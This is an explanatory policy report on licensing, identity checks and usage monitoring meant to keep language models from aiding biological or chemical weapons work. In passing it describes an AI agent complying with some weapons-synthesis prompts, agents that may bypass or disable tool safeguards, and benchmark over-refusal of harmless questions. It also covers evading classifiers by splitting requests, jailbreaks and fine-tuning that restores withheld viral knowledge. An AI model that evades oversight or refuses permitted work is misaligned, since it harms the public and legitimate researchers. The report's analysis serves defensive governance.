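# Licensing and Tracking Access to Language Models to Prevent Scientific Misuse

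## What scientific misuse is and how access to a model can be controlled

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and, when connected to other software, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Scientists use them to search the literature, plan experiments, analyse data and work out why an experiment failed. Someone who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon would need much the same help. Some researchers, companies and policy groups have therefore proposed access schemes, under which a user's access to a model, or to some of its abilities, depends on who they are. Stricter schemes require users to prove their identity, get approval for a stated purpose and accept that the provider records what they ask. The debate is mostly about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at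 a given time) and about biology.

### Misuse, fraud and dual use

Scientific misuse means using scientific knowledge, methods or tools to cause serious harm, for instance by making a pathogen more dangerous. It does not include research fraud, such as inventing data or copying a colleague's text. Fraud corrupts the scientific record, and universities, journals and funders deal with it. Access schemes don't prevent fraud, because a researcher with a genuine passport, a real laboratory and an approved project can still make up a result.

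Accidents are also a separate problem. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) use "biosafety" for accidental exposure or release during legitimate work, and "biosecurity" for preventing people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful agents. Identity checks are mainly a biosecurity measure, though a training requirement might also prevent some accidents.

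Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use research, which is legitimate work whose results or methods could also cause harm. For example, a vaccine group might study how a virus could come to spread more easily so that it knows which future strains to prepare for. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a July 2026 news report from the University of Minnesota, scientists study pathogens altered to be more transmissible or more harmful partly to predict viral evolution and design vaccines. Someone who wanted to start an outbreak would want to know the same things. Both could ask a chatbot the same question, and a correct answer would help both. They differ in intent, expertise and access to a laboratory, all of which Chan and colleagues count as part of the risk, but none of these can be determined from the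 question.

Even reviewers who have far more information find this line hard to draw. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that increases the transmissibility of a biological agent if it could have significant negative consequences for society. Under a footnote, however, reviewers should also weigh what such work contributes to medical countermeasures, and research that only *might* have such an outcome can go ahead if an independent body recommends it. That body receives a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan, and has about 90 days for its review. By then, a committee of at least five people at the research institution has already reviewed the proposal. According to CIDRAP, the American Society for Microbiology still objects that the categories are broad enough to hamper the response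 to future outbreaks.

A model provider must answer a similar question within seconds, from a few lines of text, and often without knowing who is asking. The federal policy offers little help here, because its prohibition covers purely computational work only when it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A provider's options for handling a suspicious request depend on where the model runs. A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the software that runs them. A hosted model stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud company. Users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can check, log or refuse each one.

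With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, and from then on the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers and has no account to suspend. (A company can host an open-weight model and log what its customers do with it, but a customer who dislikes the logging can download the file instead.)

Developers can try to build safeguards into a model's weights before publishing them, but *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) points out that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and share the altered version. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences rather than ordinary text, provides some evidence of this. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained the model further on 110 such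 viruses and restored part of the missing ability, giving it a modest skill at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. That skill is some way from a weapon, and Evo 2 is not a chatbot. But further training on withheld data is a general method, and anyone can use it on a model whose weights are published.

So an access scheme can restrict and log access only to hosted models. Much specialised biology software is already outside such a scheme's control. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the AI biology tools that the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

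### From refusal to the closed account

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop frontier models, has published the closest thing to a common industry list of defences, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Some of these defences limit what a model learns. For example, developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, though the Forum warns that knowledge of pathogens also enables a model to help with vaccines, so heavy filtering reduces its useful abilities. The other defences control what a model outputs and who can receive it.

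Training a model to refuse is the most basic of them. Developers collect examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals and train the model to imitate the refusals. They then have people compare alternative answers and use their preferences as a reward signal in further training. Every member company of the Forum includes refusal training in its safety framework. Refusal training changes the model's surface behaviour but does not remove the underlying knowledge. Further training can undo it, and users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts worded so that the model answers anyway. It also treats all users alike, so a model strict enough to hinder a would-be attacker will also hinder the vaccine group.

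Classifiers are automatic filters that sit outside the model and label requests or answers as allowed or suspect. Some look for keywords. Others are language models that estimate the probability that the content is harmful, and the provider blocks whatever scores too high. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it ran real-time classifiers that blocked a narrow class of content, at that time only on its Claude Opus 4 models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers can evade such filters by splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts, and that the filters can produce many false positives, wrongly flagging legitimate requests as dangerous.

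Access controls limit use of a model according to who the user is. The Forum's examples include releasing a new model first to a small group of research partners, blocking users in sanctioned countries, and verifying a customer's real-world identity, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC). A provider can also tie particular abilities to particular users, so that a verified virologist can get answers that an anonymous account would be refused. In principle, this could stop the classifier from blocking the vaccine group. The Forum lists the drawbacks as friction, privacy worries, stolen identities and the exclusion of people with good reasons to stay anonymous. In July 2025 it still marked identity verification as experimental or proposed, whereas refusal training and automatic filtering were standard. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a non-profit that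 works on nuclear and biological threats, applies the same idea to specialised software, with tiers of access that depend on how risky the tool is and how well users can establish their legitimacy.

After-the-fact monitoring means reviewing an account's behaviour over time. It requires usage records, which are logs that link requests and answers to an account. An analyst or a program can then notice an account that has returned to the same forbidden topic for weeks, even if no single message was alarming enough to block. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it monitored all its models this way, including those without the special biology classifiers, and used the results to decide when to act against a user. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the difficulty is defining an abusive pattern without invading users' privacy or flagging ordinary research.

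Agents make monitoring harder. An agent is a language model that can plan, run other programs and act on the results, so a user might give it one bland instruction and leave it to work for hours. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) argues that providers need a separate kind of monitoring for agents, because the warning signs may lie in the tools the agent runs, the code it executes and the data it opens rather than in any single exchange with the user. It also cites recent experiments suggesting that safeguards built into biology tools will probably not suffice, since a capable agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. If that is right, more of the responsibility for preventing misuse falls on the company that hosts the agent.

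Closing the account is the last resort. This is a weak penalty on a service that asks only for an email address, because the person can return under another address within minutes. It is a stronger penalty if the provider knows who the person is. A verified identity also improves monitoring, because the provider can link the records of several accounts that belong to one user. Much of the appeal of access schemes is that identity checks prevent some people from getting access and also make the later safeguards work better.

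These measures can interfere with each other. The Frontier Model Forum observes that refusing a malicious request outright may teach the attacker to vary their approach, which makes the misuse harder to detect. A provider that wants to learn who is attempting what may therefore sometimes prefer to monitor the attacker instead of refusing the request.

### Three things called a licence

People in this debate use "licence" for quite different arrangements, and arguments about one often get mistaken for arguments about another.

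A *developer licence* is permission for a company to build or release a model. It does not necessarily require checks on the model's users.

*Licence terms on weights* are conditions that a developer sets for people who download a model's weights, such as a ban on weapons work. They are legally binding, but the developer cannot see whether downloaders obey them. In its 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum mentions licensing agreements as one way makers of some biological tools try to reduce misuse. It also warns that frontier AI may help people approximate restricted tools from published papers and open-source software.

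A *user licence* is a revocable permission to use a model, or some of its abilities, which an issuer grants to a person, team or institution under conditions. The issuer could be a company or a state. The model has to be hosted, because revoking permission has little effect if the user keeps a working copy. Access schemes are built around such licences, even if their designers don't use the word.

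### Where the idea came from

The user licence grew out of work on chemistry agents in 2023. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes a system that connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals, a code interpreter and a liquid-handling robot. The system, which became known as Coscientist, looked up two standard reactions, calculated the quantities, wrote the robot's instructions, corrected its own error about a piece of equipment and produced the target compounds.

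The three chemists then asked the system to synthesize controlled drugs and known chemical weapons, without carrying out any of the syntheses. It went along with four of the 11 prompts and refused seven, five of them only after searching the web for more information. Eleven prompts to 2023 models do not show how often a current model would comply. Boiko and colleagues' more lasting warning was that where a synthesis legally required a licensed facility, a user could simply claim to have one, and the system would go ahead. A model that has only the user's word cannot verify such a claim, however well its developers train it.

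They asked for specialists to review sensitive experiments, for software to recognise unfamiliar harmful compounds, and for encryption and access control, by which they meant ordinary computer security against intruders. They did not conclude that users should need a licence. ChemCrow, another GPT-4 chemistry agent of the same year, came with a tool that screened users' requests for hazardous chemicals. In biology, Sandbrink came closer to the idea of licensing when he asked whether increasingly powerful laboratory assistants should require some form of user authentication. He left the question open, partly because giving only a few people access could entrench social inequality.

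The explicit proposal to license users came from Tang, Jin and colleagues in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (February 2024), a position paper on agents for science. Under their plan, users must take a training course and pass a test on responsible use before they can use such an agent. The system records every session and links it to the user's licence number. Auditors review the logs regularly, and users can lose their licence for irresponsible use. Tang and colleagues also suggest that researchers might have to submit their aims and the likely risks to a committee beforehand, as doctors do before a clinical study. They don't propose licensing developers, but want them to have ethics training, compliance checks by an independent board, security audits and detailed development logs.

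Tang and colleagues sketch all the essential parts of a user licence in a single paragraph, but do not specify who issues the licence, who reads the logs, what counts as irresponsible use, or what stops an unlicensed person from using a different agent. They also report no trial of the scheme. Even if these gaps were filled, a test of knowledge would do little to stop a well-trained person with bad intentions.

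*A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (2024) treats the dual-use risk of these agents as a human responsibility, to be handled through safety assessments at publication or indirect regulation by the scientific community rather than by restricting access. This approach suits risks that come from published findings, but it is less clear how it would catch someone who never intends to publish.

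*Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the licensing paper, changed the proposal in two respects. Developers would now need certification before building such agents, much as car makers must meet safety standards, while users would still need a licence, as drivers do. Surveillance would also be much lighter. Instead of tying sessions to a licence number, outside monitors would look at aggregated figures and anonymised patterns of use, with detailed external review only for critical safety incidents, to protect research secrets and the autonomy of institutions. The passage on users no longer mentions revoking licences, which is understandable because an anonymised pattern doesn't identify the user. To revoke a licence, someone, presumably the user's own institution, would still have to hold the names.

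## The case for checking who the user is

Tang and colleagues proposed licensing users without saying much about why knowing a user's identity would make a model safer. Later proposals give roughly the following argument. A provider often can't tell from the text of a request whether answering it is dangerous, but it can judge better if it knows who is asking and what they say they are working on. People are also less likely to misuse a model if they know that the provider can trace their requests. So a provider that vets its users can give scientists answers that it now refuses to everybody, and can withhold from other people some answers that it now gives. Each step is plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

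### How much a request gives away

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts with a question that a vaccine designer or an attacker might ask: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? A filter that checks only the wording will either refuse the designer or help the attacker. If it allows such questions, it also helps attackers who split a dangerous project into separate questions. Some filters try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation, but the user can invent one.

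*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models handle 542 questions that fifteen specialists wrote and sorted by risk. Marshall and colleagues think a model should refuse when an ordinary user asks any of the 249 most hazardous questions, which include some about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. They think it should answer another 144 for everyone, because these are harmless even if some sound alarming. The remaining 149 concern dual-use research, and they would have the model answer those for verified researchers.

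Each of 52 models received every question ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the two riskier groups of questions, at 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98%. Its unnecessary refusals clustered in subjects close to the boundary between harmless and risky.

Judging by content alone may explain only part of that, because at least one provider could still improve a lot without learning anything about its users. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky questions in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while its refusals of harmless questions hardly changed. The specialists also sorted the questions just by reading them. For 393 of the 542, they would treat nearly everyone the same way, with an exception for specially vetted biosecurity evaluators. Those proportions reflect how they built the test, not what people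 ask in practice. Still, the benchmark suggests that identity matters for a middle band of questions and much less for the rest of biology.

Specialised design tools, which propose new proteins or genomes, pose a different problem from ambiguous questions about vaccines, because the host may be unable to tell what a new sequence would do. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a newly designed sequence whether the result would be toxic or infectious, and software that compares sequences with those of known pathogens will miss designs that resemble nothing known. Knowing who the user is doesn't solve this, but it gives the host other evidence for judging the risk.

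### What identity and a declared purpose add

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) starts from the problem of unreadable sequences and proposes a three-tier know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for hosted biological design tools.

In the first tier, researchers apply through their own institution, which confirms their identity, judges whether the proposed use is legitimate and takes responsibility for those checks. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and can set stricter requirements for riskier tools. A small protein model might require only modest assurances, while a tool that designs whole genomes might be open only to institutions with a proven capacity for oversight. Universities, government laboratories, research hospitals and company research departments could all qualify. They could also sponsor outsiders, such as independent researchers, but would put their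 own standing at risk. The host rejects anyone on US government sanctions, terrorism or export-control lists, or with a conviction under biological weapons law.

In the second tier, software screens outputs by comparing each generated sequence with known pathogens and looking for hazardous functions. After a match, the host can freeze the output, log it and have a person check it against the user's declared purpose, without automatically ending the user's access.

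Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with two users whose outputs resemble viral proteins. The first has declared that they are developing influenza vaccines, so when the software flags the output, a reviewer sees that it fits the project and the work continues. The second has declared that they are analysing the genomes of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Viral proteins have no obvious place in that project, so the case goes to a more serious review.

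The third tier monitors behaviour over time. Repeated flags, unusual patterns of access and work that drifts from the declared project count towards a threshold, and an account that crosses it gets a review. Feldman and colleagues want a person to decide whether to suspend or revoke access.

The influenza example shows that a declared purpose can make an ambiguous output easier to interpret, but the declaration is worth little unless someone verifies it. An attacker who wanted influenza sequences would claim to be working on influenza vaccines, and the screening would then treat their outputs as expected. The attacker's institution is better placed to check this claim because it can see whether the person has a laboratory, colleagues and a real influenza project. But hiring procedures and safety committees mostly assess competence and experiments, and there is little reason to think they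 are good at detecting malice.

A passport check adds less because it establishes the user's name, which usually gives no indication of intent. Wybitul, who would use such checks for moderately risky material, expects them mainly to create an audit trail and deter misuse.

It is also unclear how well the institutional version suits chatbots. Feldman and colleagues defend the friction partly by arguing that people without an affiliation have little reason to use advanced design tools on their own. But they say popular language models are different, because a wide range of people use them legitimately. Institutional vouching might therefore work for access to a model's most hazardous biological abilities, but it would be a poor requirement for opening an account.

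### Whether traceable users behave better

*Know Your Scientist* proposes loss of access as the main penalty. Users could lose access for misrepresenting themselves, getting round safeguards or generating outputs that don't fit their declared research. An institution that kept vouching for problem users, or ignored their misconduct, could lose access for everyone who works there. Hosts would also share an exclusion list, so that a user banned from one platform couldn't move to another. Hosts could introduce these rules through their terms of service, without a new law.

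The collective penalty gives universities a reason to check users carefully, but it may be hard to use. A host that cuts off a large university punishes hundreds of people who did nothing wrong and loses a customer. The shared list raises a question of fairness. A mistaken entry could shut a biologist out of most of the tools in their field, and Feldman and colleagues leave appeals, review times and the criteria for trusting an institution to whoever runs the scheme.

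There is little direct evidence that any of this would deter a biological attacker. Feldman and colleagues support the claim that users who know about monitoring behave more responsibly by citing a 2009 study by D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta on awareness of security measures and the misuse of information systems. But misusing a computer system at work is very different from preparing a biological attack, and someone who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear being logged. Feldman and colleagues say the scheme is strongest against lone actors and is not a complete defence against states able to set up front institutions. They also concede that it can't control models people run themselves, that nobody yet knows where to set the thresholds, and that a patient insider would be hard to spot.

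Another version of the argument depends less on fear. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes that an AI company remove sensitive biology from its main model's training data and train a second version on the removed material. Customers would reach this version through a separate endpoint (a channel for sending requests to a hosted model). They would have to submit something like a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price, which would discourage casual use and help pay for monitoring.

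Several different AI systems would then check the questions and answers for signs of bioterrorism, and human experts would read the most suspicious 1% or so. If the experts found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would permanently ban the user and refer them to the FBI. It would also permanently ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the model. Before relying on this system, the company would test it by having specialists try to ask roughly 50 varied bioterrorism questions without a very high chance of being caught.

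The scheme rests on the assumption that a would-be attacker needs a lot of help. Suppose the monitoring catches any given dangerous question with probability *p*, and the attacker has to ask *n* of them. If each question is an independent chance, the probability of catching the attacker at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Greenblatt's example uses *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 100, which gives a 99.4% chance of catching the user. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 dangerous questions would therefore still almost certainly catch the user before they had finished. This calculation is meaningful only if the user's identity is known, because otherwise a user who lost an account after 20 questions could open another and ask the next 20.

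The result depends heavily on both numbers. If 30 questions are enough, the same monitor catches the attacker 79% of the time, and if ten are enough, 40%. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the monitor's chance of catching each question is independent of the others. A disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again, and if it always works, the attacker's hundredth question is no more likely to be caught than the first. Greenblatt suggests varying the monitors, for instance by using different underlying models and randomly hiding parts of the text from some of them, so that no single trick works reliably against all of them.

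A commenter on the proposal objected that a model better than human experts might give dangerous help in a handful of answers, and would also attract attackers with the resources of a state. Greenblatt replied that most of this might happen only after AI had transformed the world, but conceded that tools for designing viruses or proteins could be an earlier exception, and that a person might have to screen every request to them. Agents have since made the objection more pressing, because counting a user's messages reveals little when an agent does most of the work.

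### Who gains access and who loses it

Wybitul's own scheme bases the identity check on what the model produces. A provider would sort sensitive outputs into categories with specialists' help and decide what proof a user needs for each. In his pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and detailed answers about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to produce restricted output, the system looks up the user's credentials. If they are missing, it can refuse and explain which check would unlock the answer. In borderline cases, it can answer and log the exchange more closely.

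The provider needs a way to recognise the restricted categories of knowledge. It could train a separate model for each level of access, leaving the restricted knowledge out of the ordinary one, but Wybitul thinks this impractical because it might mean maintaining dozens of versions. Greenblatt needs only one extra model because he separates out a single field. The provider could also add existing kinds of classifiers, though a small, fast classifier may miss things that the larger model can interpret. Wybitul's most original suggestion is to confine each kind of hazardous knowledge to its own module inside the model. An attacker who kept the virology module off to avoid the check would also lose access to the virology knowledge. Nobody has shown that this works, and Wybitul describes it as entirely theoretical.

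Wybitul separates two uses of the scheme that have quite different drawbacks. In the first, a provider could ask for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. No legitimate user loses anything, since anyone who declines the check gets the same refusal as before. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, and for users it is. Whether it improves safety depends on the check, because some people will now receive material that nobody could get before, and a few of them may be dangerous.

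The provider could also put a check on answers that it now gives freely, which is the only way to stop attackers from collecting harmless-looking pieces of information. This would burden legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system, with a check on every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that identity checks would have a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. Both figures are reassuring for a provider, but they are less informative about the burden on biologists. Most of the affected queries would come from people who work with pathogens, who might ask such questions for much of the working day, and a biosafety certificate is much harder to get than an identity check. An immunology student with good reason to ask about surface proteins would have no reason to hold a certificate for handling dangerous viruses.

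In its managed-access framework, published in January 2026, NTI tries to keep the burden on users in proportion to the risk. It sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk and asks for more proof from users who want the whole model than from those who use it as a hosted service, because the host keeps control of the tool.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the hosted version |
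|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
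| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, they also need to pass a stricter identity check, such as a video call or a government document, and show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications or conference papers. NTI adds a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists. For a specific project, the host looks at grant papers or evidence of institutional oversight, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers often demand more than this before they fill a high-risk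 order, which can include a biosafety officer's signature.

NTI also makes a good case that checks can widen access in practice. Publishing a model's weights helps only people with the computers and skills to run it. A hosted version with a simple interface may reach many more scientists, even if they have to register.

The scientists NTI interviewed were less confident about who would count as legitimate. Measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Interviewees asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automated check, to make the decisions. That costs money, and small academic groups with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a response from an academic at the University of Virginia, adds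 that universities' promotion committees have only recently begun to reward researchers for releasing open software. Most would give no similar credit for a tool that requires users to register, and its makers would have to pay to keep it running.

Somebody also has to issue the credentials. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that implements several of NTI's safeguards, including tiers of access and a rule that no credential can unlock the worst outputs. However, for checking whether a user is legitimate, the software provides only an interface to which a verification service could be connected. Chan and colleagues find that customer verification is inconsistent among cloud and computing providers and that there is no binding regime for verifying access to models.

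Narrowing access is even harder while other models answer freely. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for ordinary users. The tests did not measure whether the answers were correct or useful, so this result doesn't show that the model could guide an attack. But it does mean that a user refused by one provider may lose only the time it takes to try another.

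### What happened when banks did it

Feldman and colleagues model their scheme on the rules against money laundering, which they call "a proven model from financial compliance". Banks must establish who their customers are, who really owns the companies they deal with and what an account is for. They then monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, even if nothing looks wrong. Feldman and colleagues point out that payment systems still handle enormous volumes, which shows that most customers can tolerate the checks but not that the checks reduce crime.

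Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) cites an estimate of $206 billion for financial institutions' compliance spending worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, so it deserves some caution, but independent researchers also put the total in the hundreds of billions.

The best review of whether anti-money-laundering controls work is Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025). It finds no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Authorities are also estimated to recover only a tiny share of criminal money. *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?*, an article in the Australian trade publication ifa, cites a United Nations figure of 0.1% of illicit transactions seized or frozen and a Europol figure of about 2% of criminal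 proceeds confiscated. These are rough guesses about hidden activity, but they would still be small after any plausible correction.

More reporting doesn't clearly help either. In *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) compared European Union countries over time. Countries whose banks filed more reports seemed to have more convictions in later years, but the link became statistically insignificant once the researchers controlled for both differences between countries and trends common to all of them. Convictions are an imperfect measure of success, so this does not prove that the reports are useless, but it is a reason not to judge a scheme by the number of alerts it produces.

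Banks can also appear to comply with the rules when they don't. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes how TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. The bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years, although its programme looked adequate on paper. Banks profit from the customers they are supposed to police. AI companies that vet paying customers would have a similar conflict of interest, and so would universities that vouch for their own staff.

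Meanwhile the checks shut out innocent people. Tucker's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes Alida, a retired woman in Maryland whose bank closed her account after an identity thief paid in a suspicious $10,000 cheque in her name. No other bank in the state would accept her, and clearing her name took 16 months and a volunteer lawyer. Reuter told Tucker that banks find it easier to close a foreign student's account than to investigate a transfer from home, and that they block refugees who want to send money to their families. Whole countries can be affected too. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) reports that South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance because it can't meet the global standards. A scientist mistakenly added to a shared list of banned scientists might have an experience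 close to Alida's, and the foreign student's case resembles NTI's worry about researchers at unfamiliar institutions.

Defenders of the banking rules reply that prevention is the wrong test, because the records help to catch criminals. Nazzari and Reuter accept that there is evidence for this. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, says that 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax service's criminal investigators had at least one bank filing about the main subject. The FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to such reports. According to the IRS (2026), 98% of cases that used the filings ended in conviction. Without the conviction rate for cases that didn't use them, it is hard to tell from this figure how much the filings contributed.

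Critics point out that only 11.7% of the tax investigations started from a bank filing. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, uses this to argue that the system fails. His 275 is an estimate, because the tax service had not yet published its total for the year. It seems to cover only cases that began with a suspicious activity report, and including every type of filing would give about 308. The estimate also leaves out investigations by the hundreds of other agencies that can search the data. But even a figure several times larger would be small beside 28.7 million reports, and many of those go unread. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) says the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies used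 FinCEN's search portal to access only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

Bank records therefore seem most useful once investigators already suspect someone. Such records help against drug gangs, whose crimes go on for years and give the police many places to start, but they would help less against a biological attack, where the first sign might be the outbreak. Records of language model use could still help if something else, such as a tip or a strange order for DNA, raised suspicion earlier. FinCEN already helps investigators find suspects' bank records. In the 2025 fiscal year it handled 1,065 requests to identify which institutions held accounts or transactions for particular suspects, and 58 of those requests concerned terrorism. An AI company could answer similar requests only if it knew its users' real names.

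Some of the banking system's faults come from checking nearly everybody. An access scheme for hazardous biology could avoid those faults by leaving most users unchecked. In April 2026 the American regulator FinCEN proposed letting banks concentrate on high-risk customers, with less emphasis on procedure and more on results. Regulators expect that fewer low-risk customers would then lose access to banking because of false alarms. NTI's four levels follow much the same principle. The banking record can't be used to tell whether a narrower scheme would also catch more of the right people, because banks have mostly measured the reports they file and not the crimes they prevent.

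## How OpenAI and Anthropic vet life scientists

OpenAI and Anthropic already license users for biology, through what they call trusted access or verification programmes. An organisation applies, the company decides whether to approve it, and approved scientists get answers or models that other customers can't. Both companies mainly approve organisations, and OpenAI relies on those organisations to do much of the checking of individual scientists. The companies write the rules, although the US government has helped Anthropic set up its programme.

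OpenAI's contracts and system cards (a developer's reports on a model's tests and safeguards) specify some details that Tang and colleagues left open. Anthropic's public descriptions of its biology programme are much shorter.

### Fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general models

OpenAI's programmes grew out of safeguards that it tightened in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, this was the first model that the company treated as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous abilities to the safeguards they require. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that these safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

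The Special Access Program seems to be OpenAI's oldest arrangement for life scientists. It is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They request an application from their account representative, so a small laboratory without a representative has no obvious way to apply. OpenAI considers each institution's governance, its biosafety and security controls, and what it intends to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks outputs associated with weapons or other acute risks and monitors closely for abuse.

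Trusted Access for Biology Research is easier to apply for because it has a public form and doesn't require an existing account. It covers OpenAI's mainline (general-purpose) models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the person applying to have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to their organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the organisation's mission, so a software company with no laboratory would have trouble justifying a request for help with growing viruses.

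Permitted uses include vaccine and drug development, public health, data analysis, laboratory support, biosafety work and supervised teaching, if the customer described the activity in its application. OpenAI doesn't list on the form which requests the model will stop refusing after approval, so applicants accept the conditions without knowing exactly what they will get.

Those conditions make the customer responsible for policing its own staff. OpenAI asks organisations to attest that they have misconduct policies, channels for reporting concerns, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. They also need a named person who watches for insider threats, meaning misuse by people with legitimate access. If an organisation suspects misuse, unauthorised access or any breach of the terms, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

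This is sensible in principle, because a university can see much more of its scientists' work than OpenAI can. But the contract gives the university mixed incentives. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access without a refund, "in its sole discretion", so every scientist in the programme could lose access after a prompt report. Failing to report would breach the contract, but the university would face consequences only if OpenAI found out. A university has less money at stake than a bank reporting on a profitable customer, but it may care a good deal about its reputation and its researchers' projects.

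The organisation must also cover third-party claims if someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that the law forbids from promising this. The terms set no expiry date or renewal procedure, so in practice the licence lasts until one side ends it. During that time, the organisation must report any material change to what it wrote on the form, and OpenAI can ask for more documents or change the terms by posting a new version.

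### A model for approved organisations only

GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of OpenAI models for life-science research. At its launch on 16 April 2026, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could apply for access (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the non-profit Allen Institute.

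In June, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide and offered an OpenAI-managed workspace to those without an enterprise account, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. The basic criteria stayed the same between April and June. An organisation had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good governance and safety oversight, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI took the model out of research preview on 11 September.

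OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026) gives the fullest account of the vetting. OpenAI reviews the applicant's mission, its proposed use, how it governs its research and operations, and whether it can control access safely. If the applicant is not a government body, OpenAI also verifies the business and screens it for compliance, which should make it harder to gain access through a fictitious company. The customer must then limit access to users with a legitimate need and remove them when that need ends.

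These users receive GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training on life-science data. It was modestly more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5, scoring 63.2% against 55.8% on a test of real laboratory protocols. OpenAI reports smaller gaps in medicinal chemistry (27.5% against 25.1%) and in long genomics analyses (21.6% against 20.4%). On virology troubleshooting, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.5 and perhaps slightly worse. This was the only biological risk evaluation on which it scored lower, and OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology.

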